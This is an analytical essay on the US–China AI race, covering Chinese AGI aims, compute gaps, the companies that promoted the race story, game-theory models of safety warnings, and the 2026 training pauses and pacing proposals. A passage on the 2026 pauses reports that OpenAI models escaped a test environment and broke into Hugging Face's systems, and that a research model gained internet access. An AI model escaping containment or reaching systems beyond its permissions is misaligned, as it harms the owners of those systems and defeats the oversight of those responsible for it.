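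Spending is a better guide to what a government wants than vocabulary, and on spending the sceptics have the stronger case. When China's industry ministry funded work on AGI, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse. ChinaTalk, which reported this in early 2025, found no sign of a central push to gather computing power for AGI, and Transformer later found none either. Even Zhu Songchun, the head of Beijing's institute for general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and he thinks real AGI needs a body. A state could fund his research generously without joining the race that Americans have in mind.

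The most important recent statement of Chinese policy is the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan has one cautious phrase about exploring paths towards AGI. Johanna Costigan adds that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI, and infers that Beijing regards it as a longer-term goal. Johnson wrote before these documents appeared. If AGI had been as central as he thought, the government would probably have given it more prominence, unless it wanted to keep its ambitions quiet.

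This evidence of restraint is hard to interpret because American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and a country that cannot race looks much like one that doesn't want to. Suppose an American official thinks there is an even chance that Beijing wants to reach AGI first. Suppose also that a government that wanted this but lacked the chips would have a 70 percent chance of behaving as China does, and one that didn't want it a 95 percent chance. After observing China's behaviour, the official should lower the estimate only from 50 to 42 percent. ChinaTalk's sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them across small, underused sites. A government in a hurry would probably have brought them together.

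### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Both remarks date from 2025 or before, but Costigan in March 2026 and Chan in April acknowledge that some leading Chinese companies are still aiming for AGI, though both doubt Beijing's interest in it. Others are less keen, including Robin Li, the head of Baidu, who has said that nobody knows how to reach that level of intelligence.

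Contrasting American ambition with Chinese practicality is therefore a little misleading. The American government isn't building AGI either; American companies are. Chorzempa finds the two governments' plans strikingly similar, since both governments aim to speed up the development and spread of AI and describe it as crucial to strategic competition. The companies differ more, because the American ones have far more money and chips.

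A government deciding whether to hold back its own developers needs to know how Beijing would respond, and neither Chan nor Johnson directly answers that. If Chan is right about Beijing's aims, it would give up little by forgoing superintelligence, provided it could keep using AI in factories and hospitals. Beijing licenses chatbots, which suggests that it could hold its companies back if it chose to. But if it has no great interest in AGI, it might also see no reason to stop Alibaba from trying to build it.

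Chinese leaders have less reason to be unsure of American intentions. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by announcing "a race to achieve global dominance", and President Trump was still saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, a Chinese participant complained that it made things harder for people in China arguing for safety measures. But the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the country is not consistently racing.

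In Plous's perceptual dilemma, each side wrongly thinks the other would rather arm alone. With AI, the United States may be the main country making this mistake. That would still be enough to keep both countries racing, because China would be right to expect the United States to continue.

### How far behind China is

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Chan puts this down to American export controls on advanced chips and a shortage of capital. American companies are filling data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Huawei connects many of its weaker chips into larger systems to compensate, but these use more electricity than comparable American systems to do the same work.

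China could have more total computing power than the size of its largest data centres suggests, because its chips are spread over many smaller sites. Chinese companies have also used computing power abroad and smuggled chips, according to Chan. But chips that are far apart are less useful for training a single very capable model.

Having less computing power does not make a country's models proportionately weaker. If computing capacity grew fourfold every year, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's capacity would be two years behind in computing power, but its models might trail by much less. In April 2026, Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American ones. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with more efficient designs and with distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and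 others of large-scale distillation, but Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress.

American companies are also outspending Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. America's four largest cloud companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China may catch up in some respects, since it is rapidly expanding its chip production and its own chips made up 41 percent of its market in 2025. Chan expects American export controls to slow China for a while but not stop it. He also thinks they pushed Beijing to try to make chips without foreign help.

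On public evidence, the United States is ahead in AI. But companies keep some of their best systems private, so outsiders can compare the released models better than the strongest ones. President Trump has insisted that "We are leading China, and all others". During the missile gap, by contrast, Americans feared they had already fallen behind.

People can also misjudge what a lead is worth. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line and that each advance helps the followers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without disclosing the method. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. If this continues, the leader can expect an advantage of only a few months, which is hardly worth a serious risk of catastrophe.

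Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies have not leaked so easily, and that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades. A lead in AI might also last if AI became good enough to improve itself, because whoever was first could pull away before anyone copied the method. They doubt this would happen, because returns usually diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow progress. The uncertainty in METR's assessment of automated research makes it harder to dismiss people who think a small lead could become decisive.

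### Who spread the story of the race

Many Americans heard about the race with China from companies that stood to gain from it. Transformer's article draws on a study its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when it questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

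Opponents of regulation have used the story of a race with China most. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the White House's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with the country as a reason for every policy it wanted, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules.

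The companies drew different lessons from the race. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China so that the United States would stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling them. The idea of a race is probably popular partly because it can be used to support either policy.

A company can profit from a danger that is real, and the article grants that some of the people who warn about China are sincere. But a listener should learn little from a warning that the speaker would have given anyway. If a defence contractor would tell Congress that China was racing whether or not it was, its testimony shouldn't change Congress's estimate of whether it is. The US Air Force also stood to gain from its high estimates of Soviet missiles, but only photographs of the launchers proved them wrong.

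It is also convenient for people who want cooperation with China to believe that Beijing isn't racing. Their case deserves the same scrutiny, and it holds up fairly well because much of it rests on budgets and official plans that anyone can check. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the policy work behind the chip controls that the article describes.

### Time horizon, danger, aims and strength

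Of the four possible errors, the one about the time horizon is the hardest to establish. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. They therefore saw the contest as a single round, with no later dealings in which restraint could be rewarded. If Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, that view is the error Hampton describes, on a national scale, but if AI can rapidly improve itself, the view may be accurate.

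Developers could also miscalculate by judging each new system separately. Suppose the next ten systems together carry a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly, or about 2.8 percent each. With the payoffs used earlier, 10 for winning and −90 for a catastrophe, the expected loss from each system is about 2.6. Building one seems worthwhile if the developer compares that loss with the whole prize of 10. But each system brings the developer only a tenth of the way to the prize, a gain of about 1, so building each one is a bad bet, and so is building all ten. A company could make this mistake even if it passed every review of its current models, though nothing the developers have said shows that they are making it.

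People disagree so widely about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong, but the evidence does not show that developers as a group underestimate it. The heads of AI companies who give high estimates of the risk have not overlooked it. Officials who dismiss AGI as a distraction have a weaker case, because their confidence is hard to reconcile with the acceleration that Cotra and others describe.

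The best evidence of error concerns China's aims. Americans who claim that the Chinese state is committed to reaching AGI first go beyond what its plans and spending show. It is probably true, however, that several Chinese companies want AGI, and that Beijing competes hard in AI and might not stop them. Even this weaker belief may be enough to keep an American developer building.

Few people in Washington seem to think China is already ahead in AI, so correcting their view of the two countries' current strength would change little. People there may be overestimating how long a lead would last and what they could do with it. Whether they are depends on how far AI can speed up its own development, and Anthropic has kept much of the best evidence on that from its competitors and the public.

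## Whether correcting beliefs slows a race

Anthropic had METR's published evidence redacted because it might speed up other developers. Safety warnings can also speed up rivals. A company that publishes proof of a danger may correct its rivals' view of the risk but also show them how advanced its own work is.

### Warnings that reveal progress

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) opens with this episode and then models how a competitor might react to such a warning.

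In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it or keep quiet. Publishing lets outsiders take precautions, which makes an industry-wide accident less likely. But advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a rival that reads the warning has reason to think the laboratory is ahead, even though the warning contains nothing about the laboratory's progress. The rival may then start its next training run sooner.

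In Ding's worked example, 70 percent of the projects that yield such evidence are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the rest. After a warning, the rival gains from accelerating only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. The rival believes the warning and knows that rushing has become riskier, but it may be more worried about falling behind.

Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold their findings more often. With a fairly generous reward for reporting, 18 percent of the advanced laboratories that have evidence publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. If the rival accelerated after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would publish that most warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing, and the rival would not benefit. It therefore accelerates after about 61 percent of warnings.

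Ding nevertheless proves that voluntary warnings lower the expected accident risk if nobody outside pays for them. The laboratory would suffer from the accident too. If a lower chance of that accident is all it gets from publishing, and publishing costs it money and part of its lead, it will publish only when the precautions reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste adds. Subsidies or good publicity undermine this guarantee, because a laboratory may then publish for the reward:

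| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that the rival accelerates after one | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.73 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward helps because laboratories otherwise ignore the harm an accident would do to others. Letting laboratories also report to defenders confidentially, without the rival finding out, helps much more. The rival then accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings. With the reward of 3.25, the reduction in risk is more than six times as large, even though a confidential report reaches fewer defenders.

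The guarantee assumes that the laboratory correctly judges the danger and its rival's reaction. A laboratory that underestimated how fast a rival would respond could make an accident more likely by publishing. Ding also admits that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress. The company reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

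### Knowing how close a rival is

In Ding's model, the rival has to infer the laboratory's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) examines what happens when competitors know how capable the others are. Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety in determining who wins.

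For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams don't know any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that discover they are nearly level cut back on safety, because a little recklessness can then decide who wins. When each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a reckless team can't win unless both are weak, which is usually less likely than a close race. But when enmity is low and skill counts for less, as in the last row, the race is safer if the teams know each other's capability.

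Complete ignorance is safest in this model, but developers no longer have that option. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors could say that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training.

The higher score always wins in this model, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A state that leads by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mg*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. In the paper's main example, when *m* is above about 6, the race is more dangerous if each state knows both capabilities than if it knows only its own. When *m* is 6, a state leading by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and one leading by 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the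 time. In less decisive races, knowing both capabilities reduces the danger, because close rivals gain little by cutting corners and rivals that find they are far apart compete less.

States will act on how decisive they think the race is. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI leads don't last, it would be sensible to persuade developers of that before showing them how close their rivals are. Developers who still believed the first system would decide everything might respond to that information by speeding up.

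Emery-Xu and his co-authors also quote Albert Einstein, who said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But the American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July. As with the missile gap, the programme had acquired other purposes by the time the original fear proved groundless.

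### When denial spreads

People may also resist information because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models a group working on a joint project whose prospects may turn out to be bad. The members care about the result and about how they feel while anticipating it. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away spares the member some dread but leads to a bad decision.

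Suppose each member will lose 10 if everyone carries on with the project, and 1 of that 10 comes from the member's own work. A member who accepts the news and stops will lose nothing if the others stop too, but will still lose 9 if they don't. The truth is therefore much harder to face when the others are in denial, and ignoring it adds only 1 to the loss. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If the others' optimism helps the member instead, as in a sports team, their denial makes the truth less bleak and easier to accept.

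Groups with the same facts can therefore settle into either realism or denial. Let *H* be the project's value after good news, *L* its value after bad news, *g* the chance of good news, and *a* the share of the outcome that depends on a member's own work. Both can last, for people with a certain sensitivity to dread, if

(1 − *g*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*).

With *H* = 10, *L* = −10 and *g* = 0.9, this holds whenever the others' work accounts for more than a fifth of the outcome. Bénabou also finds that when people's outcomes depend heavily on one another, worse news can lead a realistic group into denial.

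An AI race that risks a shared catastrophe fits these conditions well. A developer that stops alone removes only part of the danger, and the truth is more frightening when its rivals continue. More alarming risk estimates might therefore lead some developers to ignore the danger, especially if their rivals were already ignoring it.

The evidence for motivated belief comes from outside AI. Bénabou cites experiments in which people who learned how they ranked on an IQ test adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and much more accurately after good news. He also cites a study of the American housing bubble, which found that managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the bubble's peak than property lawyers or analysts in other industries. They risked their own money, so their optimism was apparently sincere.

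Heads of AI companies who publicly give a high chance of disaster do not deny the danger, but they may hold comforting beliefs about other matters. They may believe, as in Tan's model, that their own company's system is safer than its rivals'. They may also believe that rivals would never stop, which is comforting because their own decision to continue would then make little difference.

Bénabou recommends protecting dissenters before any bad news arrives, since afterwards everyone may prefer to silence them. His model also suggests that developers will find a danger easier to face if they know their rivals are facing it too.

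### Expectations that come true

A false belief about a rival can become true before anyone corrects it. In the earlier model with a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, a party should pause if it is at least 44 percent confident that the other will. Suppose B would pause if A did, but A puts the chance of this at only 30 percent. A then builds, and B builds in response, which is what A expected.

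An inspector who visited B at this point would correctly report that B was building, but A needs to know whether B would stop if A did. B's behaviour no longer helps A judge this, because a rival that never meant to stop would also be building. To correct the original mistake, the two would need a conditional offer, such as a date on which each will stop if the other does, with some means of checking.

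This process can happen without hostility. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers "reasonable hedging" may look like aggression to another. American export controls may be an example, since Chan thinks they pushed Beijing to make its own chips. Even if China did not set out to compete for the most powerful systems, American measures against that possibility may have left it better able to do so.

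### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. The new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covered.

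This is good evidence that correcting a belief can slow a developer, at least for a while. OpenAI learned that its models were more dangerous than it had assumed, and it held back without any promise from a rival. The announcement didn't change rivals' payoffs, and it did little to build trust because the two-week pause was already over, so rivals couldn't check it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said four days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to two incidents reported in late July but does not give its dates. The two companies may have been holding back at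 the same time without knowing it.

Some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter on pacing. Nolan lists Amodei among its signatories and reports that both companies endorsed it within hours. The earlier account on LessWrong, however, found no chief executives among the signatories. Endorsing a letter does not commit a company to slowing down by any particular amount. By early September, OpenAI was previewing Astra to important customers, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Altman said he expected progress from then on to depend on how fast alignment and safety work advanced.

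OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It then cut live internet access from frontier training and began requiring an evidence-based safety argument before a model could move to wider use. The company's view of the danger had changed again. The pause lasted eleven days, so rivals had little time to respond and OpenAI would not have lost much of any lead it had.

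Neither company's pauses show that it would give up a lead, because a developer with no rivals would also stop to repair a test environment that its models had escaped from. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company would sacrifice its lead for safety. If such a company would pause briefly after an incident 90 percent of the time, and a company determined to win would do so 80 percent of the time, seeing a pause should raise the observer's estimate only to 53 percent. A long pause with no incident to force it, while rivals kept going, would be much stronger evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

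### Shared limits and the White House accord

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers make pacing more predictable by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

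On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they propose to control the pace of the race rather than end it.

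Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offers to collaborate and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures "in kind", but objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argues that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable.

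This exchange changed what the two companies know about each other, and OpenAI's openness led a rival to reciprocate. The exchange may also have raised trust a little, since each company gave up some secrecy. But if the figures show a close race, Armstrong and his co-authors' model gives a reason to worry about publishing them. The payoffs have not changed, because neither proposal has yet produced a penalty for crossing a limit, and the companies have not agreed on what to measure.

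The White House accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump, has gone further towards outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The main American rivals accepted the same obligations together, which none of the pauses achieved. Auditors could build trust if the companies, or a body they all believe, can see the findings. The accord does less to change payoffs, because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks only embarrassment and the government's displeasure. It also does not bind Chinese developers.

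### Matching remedies to causes

When developers misjudge the danger, they need better estimates of it, and the Hugging Face incident shows that vivid evidence can sway them. Ding's results suggest sending the sensitive details to defenders confidentially. But the conclusion about the danger has to reach rivals too, because a developer that knows the risk will still build if it thinks its competitor is unaware of it. An outside evaluator could give all the developers this conclusion at once without revealing whose model it had tested.

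Making AI safer without any agreement could leave both parties worse off. In the earlier model, two parties that trust each other will both pause when the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. If safety research cuts it to 5 percent, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both build, and each can expect a payoff of −4.5 instead of 0. Safety research would still be valuable, because parties that were going to build anyway would face a much smaller risk. But parties that had kept an agreement out of fear of catastrophe would need another reason to keep it.

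Low trust makes verification necessary, and verification also limits the harm from misplaced trust by catching cheating early. A measure that leaves out reinforcement learning would not catch cheating well, and no amount of verification would resolve a true prisoner's dilemma.

If a race is a true dilemma, slowing it requires changing the payoffs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest to come first. A firm could be subject to all three without believing anything false. Liability addresses the harm to others, but a court could not collect damages after a catastrophe that ruined everyone. The firm therefore has to be charged earlier, through a fine for breaking a limit or an insurance premium that rises with the risk. At a 5 percent catastrophe probability, building alone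 was worth 5 more than a joint pause, so a penalty above 5 would remove the temptation to build alone if it were certain to be imposed.

One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Premiums would also help if developers are shortsighted in Hampton's sense, because developers would have to pay them now, whereas a catastrophe might seem too remote to matter.

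Sharing the gains makes winning less attractive and losing less frightening. In the same example, winning is worth 10 and losing −10. If the winner had to hand over 6, building alone would be worth −0.7, which is worse than a joint pause. The race would become a stag hunt, but the required trust would be 84 percent. If the winner handed over 8, the required trust would fall to 42 percent. Even generous sharing may therefore need to be combined with verification.

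Rivals would also have to believe the promise to share. Nobody could tax a state that had gained a decisive advantage over all the others, the way a government can tax a winning company. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that instead of promising to share later, the leader share other technical discoveries while the laggard stays out of the dangerous technology, so either side can stop if the other breaks the deal. They find that when the rewards for coming first are high, this works only if the gap between the two is within a certain range. A state that expects the next system to settle the contest would have little reason to value discoveries it might receive later, so the pact would have to begin well before either side thought it was about to win.
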